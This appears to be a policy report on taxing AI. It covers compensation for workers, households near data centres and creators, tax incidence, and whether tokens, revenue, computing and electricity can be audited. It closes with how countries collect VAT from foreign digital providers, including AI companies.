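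Under state unemployment insurance in the United States, employers whose former workers claim more benefits generally already pay a higher tax rate. The state doesn't need to know whether AI was involved. Strengthening that link would charge firms more for layoffs, whereas a token tax charges even a hospital that uses AI and keeps all its staff. Firms might respond by hiring more cautiously.

### Higher bills near data centres

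Residents can trace some of their losses to data centres. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A rise of $27 a month would cost a household $324 over a year. Andrea Salinas's tax would collect $8.8 million a year from a 100-megawatt data centre, enough to repay about 27,000 such households in full.

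Data centres can also lower electricity prices. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and supplies 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents for each. A group of data centres then adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours of demand. If the new lines they need cost $100 million a year, the average price falls to 9.2 cents, because more customers share the old costs. If the new lines cost $400 million a year, it rises to 11.7 cents.

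The National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group for lower taxes, cites research by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that found the more favourable result in most states. From 2019 to 2025, average prices fell by more than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in the states where demand grew fastest. That average covers all types of customer, so household bills may still have risen. Large users usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households, and adding more of them lowers the average even if no household's bill falls. A fair scheme would need figures for each utility's household customers.

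Neither of the main electricity taxes is designed to pay these households. Virginia's revenue of up to $600 million a year goes into the state's general fund (CalMatters, 2026). Divided equally among the state's roughly 3.4 million households, it would give each about $175. Salinas would split the money from a national tax equally among five federal programmes, each receiving about $350 million, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Land conservation and affordable housing may be good uses of the money, but a family in Ohio would still have to pay the higher bill.

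Local taxes are better at making up for the harms. In 2025, Henrico County in Virginia raised its tax on data-centre computers from 40 cents to $2.60 per $100 of assessed value, according to the AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives*. At the new rate, equipment assessed at $1 billion brings in $26 million in a year, though the amount falls as the machines age. *Data Centers in the City of Santa Clara* reports that data centres account for about $16 million a year of what the Californian city's publicly owned utility pays into the general fund. That is around $120 per resident.

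A community can also bargain before construction starts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments, analyses agreements in which developers promise benefits to the places that host their projects. These agreements can cover problems that a state tax would miss, such as noise, though a small town may be negotiating with one of the richest companies in the world.

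Cash can make up for a higher electricity bill, but it does less for someone who has no running water. Faivre and Cen cite accounts of data centres affecting water pressure nearby. In those places, the revenue should go towards pipes and wells, or the local authority should limit how much water the data centre takes.

### What would a novelist get?

Creators' losses are the hardest to trace. Faivre and Cen note that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens. If the government divided all $5.25 billion from a 3% tax equally among those tokens, the payment would be 0.035 cents per token. The author of a 130,000-token novel would get $45.50 a year, and no money would be left for displaced workers.

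Lawsuits have produced much larger payments. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The novelist would need 66 years to receive $3,000 from the tax. But the settlement was for downloading pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that using books to train the models was fair use, so authors can't count on similar sums when a company buys its copies legally.

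Paying by the token would also base compensation on how much data people contributed rather than how much they lost. An illustrator may lose commissions because a model can imitate a distinctive style it learned from a few dozen pictures, while the owner of a huge archive of forum posts loses nothing. A tax on AI sales is only loosely connected to such losses, since it applies whether the customer uses AI to calculate taxes or to make a book cover.

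Faivre and Cen suggest measuring something easier, such as the number of training samples made by people, and giving tax credits to developers that pay creators. If a developer could subtract whatever it paid creators from its tax, it might sign a few large deals with publishers and ignore everyone else. A credit for each creator paid would encourage developers to pay many creators, though perhaps very little each.

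European countries have long dealt with a similar problem. Germany began charging makers of recording equipment in the 1960s because people were copying music at home and nobody could track each copy. Many European countries now add a private-copying levy to the price of phones, computers or blank discs. Collecting societies, which manage creators' rights, share out the money using evidence such as sales, broadcasts and surveys. The payments are only roughly accurate, but exact payments would require monitoring what people copy.

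Several Europeans have proposed something similar for AI. A bill from a group of French legislators in 2023, which did not become law, would have taxed AI companies when nobody could identify the works behind an output and given the money to collecting societies. Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, has suggested a levy on AI output that can replace human work, to finance the societies' social and cultural funds. In 2024 GEMA, the German music society, proposed a licence that would give its members 30% of an AI provider's net income from generated music. Such a licence may suit a music generator, but if societies for music, writing, art and film each claimed 30% of a general chatbot's income, the claims would total 120%.

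The comparison with home copying has limits. A private-copying levy compensates for copies of particular songs, and surveys can show which songs people copy. AI mostly harms creators by producing new work that competes with theirs, and nobody can reliably say which earlier works contributed to it. The EU's highest court also ruled in 2010 that countries may not charge the levy indiscriminately on equipment bought for clearly professional use. An AI levy with the same rule would lose most of its base, because most AI revenue comes from businesses.

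A collective fund is more realistic than individual royalties. France already reserves a quarter of the money from its private-copying levy for festivals, training and new work. Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, goes further. Its findings describe AI as a product of everyone's books, songs, art, journalism and conversations, which is an argument for paying the whole public.

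Many creators would object to either, because they want the right to refuse, and a levy usually replaces that right with a payment. If a writer's complaint is that a company used a memoir without asking, $45.50 a year doesn't resolve it. Members of the European Parliament sided with creators in early 2026, calling for fair pay but rejecting a flat-rate licence for training.

### Who would bear the tax?

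Casar wants AI providers to pay, not consumers, and Ron Wyden's staff expect their tax on data centres to fall mainly on the largest technology companies. The companies may bear most of the tax at first, because computing is scarce at present and data centres take time to build. If the elasticity of supply is 0.2 and that of demand is 0.4, the formula for competitive markets puts a third of the tax on buyers. Over several years, however, operators can respond to the tax by building fewer data centres, which could shift most of it to their customers. If the elasticity of supply rises to 3 and that of demand stays at 0.4, buyers bear 88%.

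Casar's model, the Universal Service Fund, has problems that an AI tax could share. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* praises the fund, which subsidises telephone service for poor households and adjusts its fee every quarter to raise what it needs. Phone companies pay the fee, but most add it to customers' bills as a separate line. Between 2000 and 2025, the rate rose from under 6% to more than 36% of the revenue it applies to, largely because that revenue shrank. An AI tax with a fixed revenue target could climb in the same way if customers moved to exempt models.

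Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation calls an AI excise regressive, meaning that it would take a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. It would if both had the same subscription: a 3% tax on $20 a month is $7.20 a year, or 0.024% of a $30,000 income and 0.0036% of a $200,000 one. But richer people are probably more likely to subscribe. If 10% of households earning $30,000 subscribed and 50% of those earning $200,000 did, the tax would take an average of 0.0024% of income from the first group and 0.0018% from the second, which is only slightly regressive.

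Most of the tax would reach households indirectly, through the prices of things that businesses make with AI. Even if American households bore the whole $5.25 billion, it would cost them an average of about $39 a year. Poorer families spend a larger share of their income, so the tax would take a larger share of it. But richer families would pay more in dollars, so an equal payment to every household would leave most poor families better off. Lee Lockwood told Bloomberg Government that exceptions for some income brackets could make consumption taxes progressive too, but doubted that such exceptions were politically viable.

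Small software companies might suffer more than consumers. Suppose one has $1 million of sales, spends $400,000 on access to models and makes a profit of $50,000. If its supplier passes on a 3% tax and the company can't raise its own prices, the tax costs it $12,000, nearly a quarter of its profit. A large customer could negotiate a discount. In the op-ed, Casar wanted a higher rate for AI used by big corporations. That would help small firms, but someone would have to stop big corporations from buying through them.

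### When a payment is the wrong remedy

Some people harmed by AI need a decision changed. If a bank's model rejects a family's mortgage application because of their race, a payment from a national fund doesn't get them a house, and the bank can go on using the model. A court can order the bank to reconsider the application, pay damages and stop using the model. A tax does none of these things, and a bank doesn't pay more tax for discriminating.

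Victims of privacy loss may also not know about it for years. A model might be trained on someone's medical records and reveal them only when another user asks the right question. The loss to the patient could be enormous and the developer's gain from one more record close to nothing, so Faivre and Cen doubt that any feasible payment could match the harm. Money also can't make the records secret again, though the developer could have prevented the harm at little cost by leaving them out of the training data.

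## Can tokens and computing power be measured well enough to tax?

A tax authority can measure AI revenue and electricity use fairly well, because customers and utilities keep records that the developer doesn't control. Token counts are less reliable because the company that owes the tax usually does the counting. Almost nobody keeps a record of computing operations. The biggest gaps are in AI use that involves no sale, such as a bank running a downloaded model on its own machines.

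### One web page, four taxes

Suppose a customer asks Claude Fable 5.2 for a web page, and the model writes 10,000 tokens. At the list price of $40 per million tokens, the page costs 40 cents, ignoring the charge for the short request. Suppose also that writing the page takes 2 quadrillion arithmetic operations and 5 watt-hours of electricity.

A government could collect 1 cent on this page by charging $1 per million tokens, 2.5% of the price, half a cent per quadrillion operations, or $2 per kilowatt-hour. The table shows what each tax would raise if the model became twice as efficient.

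| Base | Amount for the page | Tax now | Half the computing per token, same price | Half the computing per token, half the price | Half as many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10,000 | 1 cent | 1 cent | 1 cent | 0.5 cents |
| Revenue | 40 cents | 1 cent | 1 cent | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Operations | 2 quadrillion | 1 cent | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Electricity | 5 watt-hours | 1 cent | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents |

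Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing operations because a token tax doesn't fall when a model needs less computing. But a developer can also train its model to write more concise code or to reason less before it starts. If this halves the number of tokens, the tax halves too, even though the customer gets the same page, so tokens are not a stable measure of value either.

Taxing electricity is a better way to reduce power use than taxing operations, because it also rewards new chips that do the same arithmetic with less power.

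However, electricity is a poor base for taking a share of AI's value. At the $2 rate, which is 200 times the 1 cent Andrea Salinas proposes, the operator of a data centre drawing 100 megawatts around the clock would owe $1.75 billion a year. Few companies would build one in a country that charged that much. At Salinas's rate, the tax on the web page would be 0.005 cents.

### Who keeps the records

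| Base | Who has the records | How a company could lower the figure | What the tax misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Developer or reseller | Change how the model splits text, or leave out hidden reasoning | Training, and models that firms run themselves |
| Revenue | Seller and customer | Bundle AI with other products, or sell cheaply to a related company | Free and internal use |
| Operations | Cloud company or data-centre owner, as an estimate | Understate how busy the chips were | Computing abroad |
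| Electricity | Utility | Divide a site to stay under a size threshold | Computing abroad, and small sites |

Operations are hard to count because cloud companies generally charge for machine time. A chip that can do 1 quadrillion operations a second could do at most 3.6 quintillion in an hour. If answering customers uses 10% of that capacity and training uses 40%, a tax authority that saw only the bill for an hour's rental couldn't tell whether the chip had done 0.36 quintillion operations or 1.44 quintillion.

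A government could tax the rental of computing power. Faivre and Cen think a percentage of the price may work better than a fixed charge per hour, since the price reflects the computing's value. But a company that uses its own chips pays no rent, so they conclude that a tax on internal use would have to be a fixed amount per unit.

Irwin and colleagues concede that computing operations may be easier to audit than tokens. But they object that operations reveal too little about which model a customer used, so the government couldn't set different rates for different models. They are open to combining a tax on tokens with a tax on operations.

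Utilities already have the electricity figures, but their meters can't separate AI from other uses in the same building. Faivre and Cen ask whether the power used to produce a page of search results counts as AI if those results later help to train a model. One option they consider is to tax all the data-centre use of any firm whose marketing says it sells AI. That would be simple and might discourage exaggerated claims, but it would also give companies a financial reason to drop the word "AI" from their advertising while selling the same product.

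Counting tokens across a whole country is possible, at least roughly. China's National Data Administration put average use at more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to a press report cited in *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026). At Mark Cuban's maximum rate of 50 cents per million, the tax on 140 trillion tokens would be $70 million. A 10% counting error, which hardly matters in a national statistic, would change the tax by $7 million a day.

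### Why the same text can have different token counts

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ between models. A developer facing a fixed charge per token could switch to a tokenizer that produces longer tokens and report fewer of them for the same answer. Irwin and colleagues are not very concerned about this, because processing fewer tokens generally saves energy.

According to The AI Daily Brief, David Friedman objects to a token tax because Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English, and some languages with little training text take 10 to 15 times as many. At Cuban's maximum rate, the tax on a 1,000-token letter in English would be 0.05 cents, while the same letter in a language that takes 12 times as many tokens would be taxed 0.6 cents. A percentage tax would have the same bias, because customers already pay the developer for every token.

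Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap between languages. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, its sample sentence took 24 tokens in both English and Chinese. In Gujarati it took 33, down from 145 with the previous tokenizer. At a fixed rate per token, the tax on the Gujarati sentence would therefore have fallen by 77%, with no change in what the customer received. Irwin and colleagues suggest separate rates for each language and family of models, but officials would have to revise those rates whenever a developer changed its tokenizer.

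Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed customers only a short summary of this reasoning but charged for all of it. If Fable 5.2 needed 20,000 tokens of reasoning to write the web page, the price would rise from 40 cents to $1.20. A customer who saw only the page couldn't check whether the model had used the extra 20,000 tokens.

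Services can also report different amounts of stored text for the same model. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o directly and through 10 gateways, which are companies that resell access to several developers' models. OpenAI's own service reported that 49% of the tokens the model read came from storage, while seven gateways reported none. If a law exempted stored tokens, customers of those seven gateways would pay nearly twice as much tax as OpenAI's direct customers on the same text.

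Subscriptions don't put a price on each token. If a customer pays $20 a month and has the model write 2 million tokens in that time, those tokens would cost $80 at Fable 5.2's list price. If every customer were like this one, the starting rates in Greg Casar's bill would produce a tax per customer of $1.60 based on the value of the tokens or 60 cents based on revenue, and the company would owe the larger amount. The token test is therefore useful for subscriptions that give heavy users a large discount.

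But the tax authority would need an up-to-date market price. OpenAI's effective price fell 38% between the start of August and early September 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Valuing tokens sold in early September at the 1 August price would have overstated their worth by 61%.

### What researchers have found about false counts

Most research on misreported tokens is about sellers who overstate the count to overcharge customers. A seller trying to avoid tax would want to understate it, but the tax authority would have the same difficulty checking the count as customers do, because the seller controls most of the evidence.

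*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word "Damascus". A model might write it as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The seller could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and the customer would see the same word.

Artola Velasco and colleagues then tested a stricter rule, under which the seller must also reveal how likely the model was to choose each token, so customers can challenge an implausible split. A simple program still found longer splits that looked plausible. With a small version of Meta's Llama model, the program raised the token count by up to 11.2%, 1.8% or 0.28%, depending on how many unlikely tokens the model's settings allowed.

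They prove that when the price of an answer is the sum of the prices of its tokens, charging by the character is the only way to ensure that the seller gains nothing from a false split. "Damascus" has eight letters however the seller divides it. The same reasoning favours the 10-kilobyte unit in Senator Mark Kelly's bill, which Leahey found odd. The size of a text in kilobytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The web page might be 40 kilobytes, or four units. But a law that counted only the finished page would miss any hidden reasoning, and it would still treat languages differently, because an English letter takes one byte in the standard encoding and a Gujarati letter takes three.

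Hidden reasoning allows much larger errors. Hoque and colleagues attacked three published methods for checking it. In one, the seller submits its reasoning in blocks of 256 tokens, and software checks whether a sample of the blocks is relevant to the answer. Repeating some of the blocks raised the token count by 550% on average without detection. When the auditor rejected exact copies, adding a few stray tokens to each copy still allowed a 537% increase. Repeating the whole reasoning raised the count by 1,469%, which would raise a $100 bill to $1,569.

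Another method uses the question and answer to predict how long the reasoning should have been. A seller that supplied the auditor's training data could raise the prediction by 247%. Even when customers could read all the reasoning, a seller could overstate the token count by 51% without failing a statistical test. A seller may be able to understate the count just as easily by submitting only some of the relevant blocks.

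Some sellers may inflate bills without reporting a false token count. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a seller can secretly make a model write more, for example by adding an instruction to elaborate. Each of the five techniques tested made answers more than 10 times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues test for this by asking a question twice, requesting a longer answer the second time. The second answer is much longer unless the service was already padding its answers. The test flagged 7 of 15 live services, which is evidence of padding but not proof. A token tax would make padding more expensive for customers, because they would also pay tax on the extra words.

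Ordinary bills seem more accurate than these attacks might suggest. Lin and colleagues found that eight of the 10 gateways charged exactly what their published prices and reported token counts implied, while the other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%.

A government can also make use of the seller's incentive to bill for more tokens. At Fable 5.2's price, a seller gains $40 by adding a million tokens to a customer's bill, but at Cuban's maximum tax rate it saves only 50 cents by hiding a million from the government. If the law requires the seller to report the same total to the customer and the government, hiding tokens costs it far more in revenue than it saves in tax. A dishonest seller could keep two sets of figures, but auditors could compare its tax return with its customers' invoices.

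The tax that Irwin and colleagues propose needs even less counting, because it is a percentage of what the customer pays for tokens. If a customer pays 40 cents for a web page, a 10% tax is 4 cents whether the invoice lists 10,000 tokens or 20,000. Tax officials would still need to know the number of tokens to charge a fixed amount per token, or to value free and internal use.

### A three-stage audit

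Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies do much of the checking, since many developers' models answer requests on those companies' machines. The cloud company would first compare the developer's token count with its own logs. Cloud companies already record how much computing a customer uses and whether it is for training or inference. The law would require them to record token use as well, without exposing what people had asked.

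If that failed, the government would use a standard rate, based on the average number of tokens each type of model uses per request. Irwin and colleagues take the idea from Norway, which has long taxed oil companies on a standard price instead of the price they report. Suppose a developer reports 100 billion requests averaging 500 tokens, but the standard for its model is 1,000. At 50 cents per million tokens, the tax would be $50 million instead of $25 million.

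As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect how the model generated its answers. Developers would resist, because the inspection could expose trade secrets.

In a table comparing possible taxes, Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax "high" on how easily a government could audit it. Yet they admit that nobody has worked out how to check tokens from outside or set standard rates, so for now the government would have to inspect the model itself.

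The standard rate has further weaknesses. A request for tomorrow's weather may take 50 tokens and a programming task a million, so an average is of little use unless officials know what customers are asking for. The standard would apply only when the reported count fell below some threshold. If the threshold were 80% of the average, a developer could report 80% every time, and could also understate the number of requests.

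Officials would also need to know which model answered each request. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes gateways that replace the requested model with a weaker one for some or all requests. In Lin and colleagues' tests, software recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5, but only 13% of answers from one gateway that claimed to sell the same model. A tax at GPT-5's standard rate would have been wrong for most of that gateway's answers.

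The cloud company's check also loses most of its value when the same company developed the model. Google runs Gemini in its own data centres, so it would be checking itself. Irwin and colleagues say only that the same duties should apply to the combined company. Separate companies are not always independent either, since Amazon and Google have both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

An auditor could roughly check a company's reported token count against its electricity use. At the web page's figure of 5 watt-hours per 10,000 tokens, a data centre drawing 100 megawatts could generate about 4.8 trillion tokens a day. If Google said it used such a site only to answer customers, but reported 1 trillion tokens a day, the auditor would have good reason to ask questions. The check could reveal only large errors, because the electricity used per token varies with the model and the chip.

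A better solution would work like the sealed meter on a petrol pump. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a record of the program it ran. Irwin et al. and Hoque et al. both see this as a promising way to verify token counts. Engineers would still have to make it work across very large data centres without slowing the models much or revealing what customers had asked.

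### Models that firms run themselves

When a firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, there is no seller, no invoice and no cloud company to check how much it uses. Estimates of how common this is vary by source. Fortune reports that 3.6% of businesses on Ramp, a company spending platform, use open-source or Chinese models, while Chinese models supplied nearly half of US businesses' tokens on OpenRouter in July. Ramp's figure probably misses many firms that run a free model on machines they already own, since they have no AI supplier to pay.

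Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, which would help with the largest open models. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes of memory even when compressed, so a firm would need several data-centre chips to run it. Smaller models run on ordinary laptops, which no government is likely to register.

Under Casar's bill, a firm could owe tax for using an open-weight model to cut workforce costs. It would have no AI revenue, so its tax would depend on the value of its tokens. Only the firm can count those tokens, but officials could price them by looking up what hosting companies charge for the same model.

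Suppose a bank runs 200 billion tokens a year through a downloaded model, and hosts charge between 40 cents and $1 per million. At those prices the tokens are worth $80,000 to $200,000, and a 2% tax would bring in $1,600 to $4,000. An auditor who spent a week on the bank's logs and staffing decisions could easily cost more than that, so taxing the deployer makes sense only for very large users.

PRIA would also tax companies that modify certain large models. Faivre and Cen warn that it is hard to say when such a company becomes a developer, since almost every company that builds on a model trains it further for its own purposes. Taxing that training could lead companies to use models that suit their work less well.

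Cuban's exemptions for open-source models and personal devices would avoid these problems, but exempting open models rewards customers for switching, especially from cheap closed models. Suppose two firms each use 10 billion tokens a month and the tax is 50 cents per million:

| Closed model's average price | Monthly bill | Tax | Saving from an exempt open model at the same price |
|---|---|---|---|
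| $20 per million tokens | $200,000 | $5,000 | 2.4% |
| $1 per million tokens | $10,000 | $5,000 | 33% |

The first firm would probably stay with its supplier. The second could cut its total cost by a third, and it might not need its own machines. If the exemption covers open models wherever they run, the firm can buy access to one by the token from a hosting company and pay no tax. A developer could also publish the parameters of its cheapest model and keep selling access to it tax-free.

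A narrower exemption would cover only personal devices, and every company that sells access would pay the tax, whether its model is open or closed. Hobbyists would still pay nothing. Firms with their own servers would also avoid the tax, but Faivre and Cen think that few companies outside the AI industry would build their own systems to avoid a low tax, because building them is expensive. They suggest adding a tax on data centres if many companies did.

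### AI that developers use themselves

Developers also use their own models, for instance to write code or run internal research. This use may involve no price and no customer, so a tax on sales would miss it. That would give a company with its own model an advantage over a competitor that has to buy access.

Casar's bill would count some transactions between related companies, which would make it harder for a developer to sell access cheaply to its own subsidiary. Work inside a single company involves no transaction, so it would count only if the bill covers all the tokens a company processes, not just those it sells.

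Even then, much of this internal use would go untaxed, because the company pays the larger of two amounts rather than their sum. Suppose a developer sells $1 billion of AI services and uses tokens worth another $400 million itself. At the starting rates, 2% of all its tokens is $28 million and 3% of its sales is $30 million. It pays $30 million, the same as if it had used none itself. Its internal use would raise the tax only if it were worth more than half its sales.

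In an op-ed before the bill, Casar wanted to measure both tokens and the computing power used to train and run models. Counting computing power would have covered training and captured more internal use, but it would also have required the estimates of operations that make a compute tax difficult to administer. Ron Wyden's plan avoids these estimates by calculating an operator's minimum receipts from costs such as wages, rent and electricity, which already appear in its accounts.

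### When the computing is abroad

A tax on electricity or computing power applies only where the machines are. Training is especially easy to move, because no customer is waiting for an answer. How much work would move depends on the tax rate. According to Leddy, the Cato Institute's Scott Lincicome warns that blocking data centres in the United States would send the work overseas, but he also predicts that companies would build data centres in the US without subsidies. If that is right, a charge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would probably drive few of them away.

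Taxes on tokens and revenue can instead be based on the customer's country, if the seller can establish which country that is. Irwin and colleagues see this as a way for countries without large AI companies to share in the gains, and mention Greece and Argentina as examples of where customers might be.

Their audit would work least well in those countries. Greece can tax a sale to someone in Athens, but it would struggle to make an American cloud company check token logs in Virginia, or to inspect a model in California. It would have to rely mainly on the developer's own figures and its Greek customers' invoices.

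## Can countries collect VAT from foreign digital providers, and does that carry over to AI?

Greece and many other countries already rely on foreign sellers' own figures to collect VAT on digital services, and most large sellers pay. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that also drafts international tax standards, counts 116 jurisdictions with rules for this in its *Overview and implementation status of internationally recommended solutions for digital trade* (2026). That experience suggests a country could collect a tax on consumer AI subscriptions from foreign providers. It is much weaker evidence that a country could collect one on business use, because VAT raises almost nothing from most business purchases.

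### A student's subscription

Suppose a student in Munich subscribes to a chatbot for €20 a month before tax. The International VAT/GST Guidelines, which the OECD completed about ten years ago, apply the destination principle to services delivered remotely, so the VAT belongs to the country where the consumer usually lives, here Germany. Irwin and colleagues worry that AI companies will avoid tax by moving their digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. That can reduce the tax a company owes on its profits, but it doesn't change the VAT on the student's subscription.

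The seller has to establish where the student lives. EU rules generally require two pieces of evidence that agree, such as the billing address, the country of the bank card, the student's IP address or the country code of a phone's SIM card. A student who gives a Munich address and pays with a German card has supplied two that agree, even while on holiday in Spain. A VPN can disguise the IP address, but few people would get a foreign card and address to save a few euros a month.

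German VAT is 19%, so the seller adds €3.80 and charges €23.80. A seller with customers in all 27 EU countries once had to deal with up to 27 tax authorities. The One Stop Shop, an online portal, lets the seller register in one country and file one quarterly return listing its sales and the VAT due for each customer's country. The tax authority where it registered then passes the money on to those countries. For a million subscribers like the student, the seller would pay €11.4 million in German VAT each quarter.

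A company with no office in the EU can register for VAT in any member state it chooses. VAT Calc, which sells tax software, lists EU VAT rates of 17% to 27% and no minimum sales threshold below which such companies are exempt. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to Europeans through Irish companies, so they can use the scheme for EU businesses.

If the student subscribes through an iPhone app, Apple usually accounts for the VAT, because EU law generally treats an app store as the seller of the digital services it handles. The OECD recommends this approach. From July 2028 the EU will also make platforms for passenger transport and short-term rentals pay VAT when their sellers don't, according to Bloomberg Tax's *European Commission Publishes Implementation Strategy for VAT in Digital Age Package* (2025). For AI, collecting VAT through platforms would help most with small apps, since a tax authority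 can deal with one app store more easily than with thousands of developers.

### A business contract

Now suppose a software company in Munich buys €10,000 of access to the same developer's models through an API, the connection that lets its programs send requests. The company gives the developer its VAT number, which the developer checks in an EU database before sending an invoice without VAT. Under the reverse charge, the company then declares €1,900 of VAT on its German return and claims a €1,900 credit on the same return, so it pays no net VAT on the purchase. Germany collects the tax later, when the company sells its product to consumers.

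Banks, insurers, hospitals and schools would have to pay some of the tax, because they mostly sell services that are exempt from VAT and so can't claim full credit for the VAT on what they buy. If a bank can recover only 20% of its VAT, the €10,000 of AI costs it €1,520 in tax, an effective rate of 15.2%. That is about five times the starting rate on AI revenue in Greg Casar's bill.

European VAT therefore already taxes some of the business use of AI that worries Casar. A bank that replaces its call-centre staff with an AI model bought from a vendor pays VAT on the model but paid none on the wages. It would also pay VAT on an outside call centre, so the tax discourages buying services in general rather than AI in particular.

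Sellers have to distinguish businesses from consumers, and the tax gives business customers a reason to identify themselves. An EU seller of digital services can treat every customer as a consumer until the customer supplies a VAT number. Australia has similar rules, and KPMG's *Digitalized economy taxation developments summary* describes draft guidance there on taking "reasonable steps" to check a customer's status. A seller can use customer declarations, its own business records and checks of the customer's registration for GST, Australia's version of VAT.

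### How much countries collect

The EU's one-stop schemes collected €38.8 billion in VAT in 2025, up from €33.1 billion in 2024, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *VAT on e-commerce*. Most of that came from EU businesses selling across borders and from small imported parcels. Companies outside the EU that sell services to European consumers declared €3.2 billion in VAT, up from €2.8 billion. At an average VAT rate of about 20%, that implies sales of about €16 billion.

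Only 5,628 companies were using that scheme for non-EU service sellers at the end of 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report on the application of the VAT e-commerce package for 2024* (2025). They declared an average of about €500,000 each, and the largest surely declared far more. Many of the best-known foreign companies are not among them. An American developer that sells through an Irish subsidiary, for example, counts as an EU business, so its VAT is part of the €27.9 billion that such businesses declared in 2025.

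These figures don't measure how much VAT sellers failed to pay. The European Court of Auditors, in *E-commerce* (2019), noted that nobody had estimated the EU's losses on cross-border services, and criticised weak checks by national authorities. Rising revenue doesn't show that sellers are paying more of the VAT they owe, because people have also been spending more online.

New Zealand has charged 15% GST on digital services from abroad since October 2016, and Australia has charged 10% since July 2017. Unlike the EU, both exempt small foreign sellers, those with annual sales below NZ$60,000 in New Zealand or A$75,000 in Australia. A threshold makes sense because filing has a fixed cost. If registering and filing in a country costs $5,000 a year, a seller with $20,000 of sales there and a 15% tax would spend $5,000 to hand over $3,000 in tax.

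Many lower-income countries have adopted the same system. The OECD's count includes 25 jurisdictions in Africa and 26 in Asia, and KPMG reports that Botswana issued its rules in May 2026. Tax authorities in these countries often have few staff who can investigate a company abroad. The OECD (2026) is therefore extending Tax Inspectors Without Borders, which sends experienced auditors to developing countries, to cover VAT on digital trade. The auditors will help compare the companies selling in a country with those registered for VAT there, and pursue any that haven't registered.

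The programme's earlier work shows how much harder it is to collect a tax than to assess it. Since 2012 its audits have led to $6.39 billion in tax assessments but only $2.40 billion in payments, or about 38%. Some of the difference is probably from bills that companies disputed successfully or had not yet paid.

Indonesia publishes unusually detailed figures on the VAT it collects through foreign digital providers. Its tax authority appoints foreign companies by name to collect the tax from Indonesian customers. According to Antara, the national news agency, these companies collected 3.9 trillion rupiah in 2021, 8.44 trillion in 2024 and 9.19 trillion (more than $500 million) in the first 11 months of 2025. A rise in the VAT rate from 10% to 11% in 2022 explains only a small part of this growth. By the end of April 2026, Indonesia had appointed 264 companies, of which 232 had begun paying,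 according to VietnamPlus' *Indonesia removes OpenAI from VAT collection list for digital services*.

That 88% covers only companies that the authority has found and appointed, so it is not a compliance rate. *Behind SPP-TDLN*, by Jalin, the state-linked payments company that runs a new collection system, notes that many platforms remain outside the arrangement. Indonesia's tax chief, Bimo Wijayanto, expects the new system to nearly double the tax base. If he is right, the appointed companies account for only a little over half of the spending on which VAT is due.

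### When the buyer owes the tax

When an out-of-state seller did not collect sales tax, American states long relied on the buyer to pay a "use tax" at the same rate. On a $20 monthly subscription taxed at 6%, the buyer would have to remember to declare $14.40 a year, too little to justify an audit. Many states added a line for use tax to their income-tax forms, but research by staff of the Minnesota House of Representatives found that only about 2% of taxpayers in those states reported any.

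In 1992 the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Quill v. North Dakota* that a state could require a seller to collect sales tax only if the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop or a warehouse. The Court abandoned that rule in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* in 2018. South Dakota's law applied to sellers with more than $100,000 of sales or at least 200 transactions in the state, and almost every state with a sales tax soon adopted similar laws.

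The American experience strongly supports collecting any tax on consumer AI from the seller, but it is of limited help with foreign companies. If a Californian company ignores a tax judgment from South Dakota, California's courts have to enforce it. They don't have to enforce one from Greece, nor does a Chinese court have to enforce one from the United States.

### What AI companies charge now

AI developers have mostly joined the system that software and streaming companies already used. OpenAI and Anthropic add VAT to consumer subscriptions in the EU and Britain, and both let business customers enter a tax number. OpenAI began adding Japan's 10% consumption tax in January 2025. Google and Microsoft charged VAT on other digital services long before they sold access to language models, so they could add AI to their existing returns.

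Indonesia appointed OpenAI as a VAT collector in November 2025. The tax authority said then that appointing AI companies showed how the digital economy was supporting state revenue. In April 2026 Indonesia removed OpenAI from the list, calling this an administrative adjustment without explaining further. It appointed Perplexity AI, which runs an AI search service, the same month. In May it added Kling AI, which sells AI video generation, and PLAUD, which sells AI note-taking devices (Zatnika, 2026, *DGT Appoints Two AI Companies as VAT Collectors for Electronic Commerce*).

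ChatGPT may still be taxed in Indonesia despite OpenAI's removal. The listed company was OpenAI OpCo LLC, and another company in the group may have taken over its Indonesian contracts. App stores may also collect VAT on the subscriptions they sell. But a government that lists companies by name has to update the list after every reorganisation. A rule that applies to any seller above a threshold, as in Australia, doesn't need these updates.

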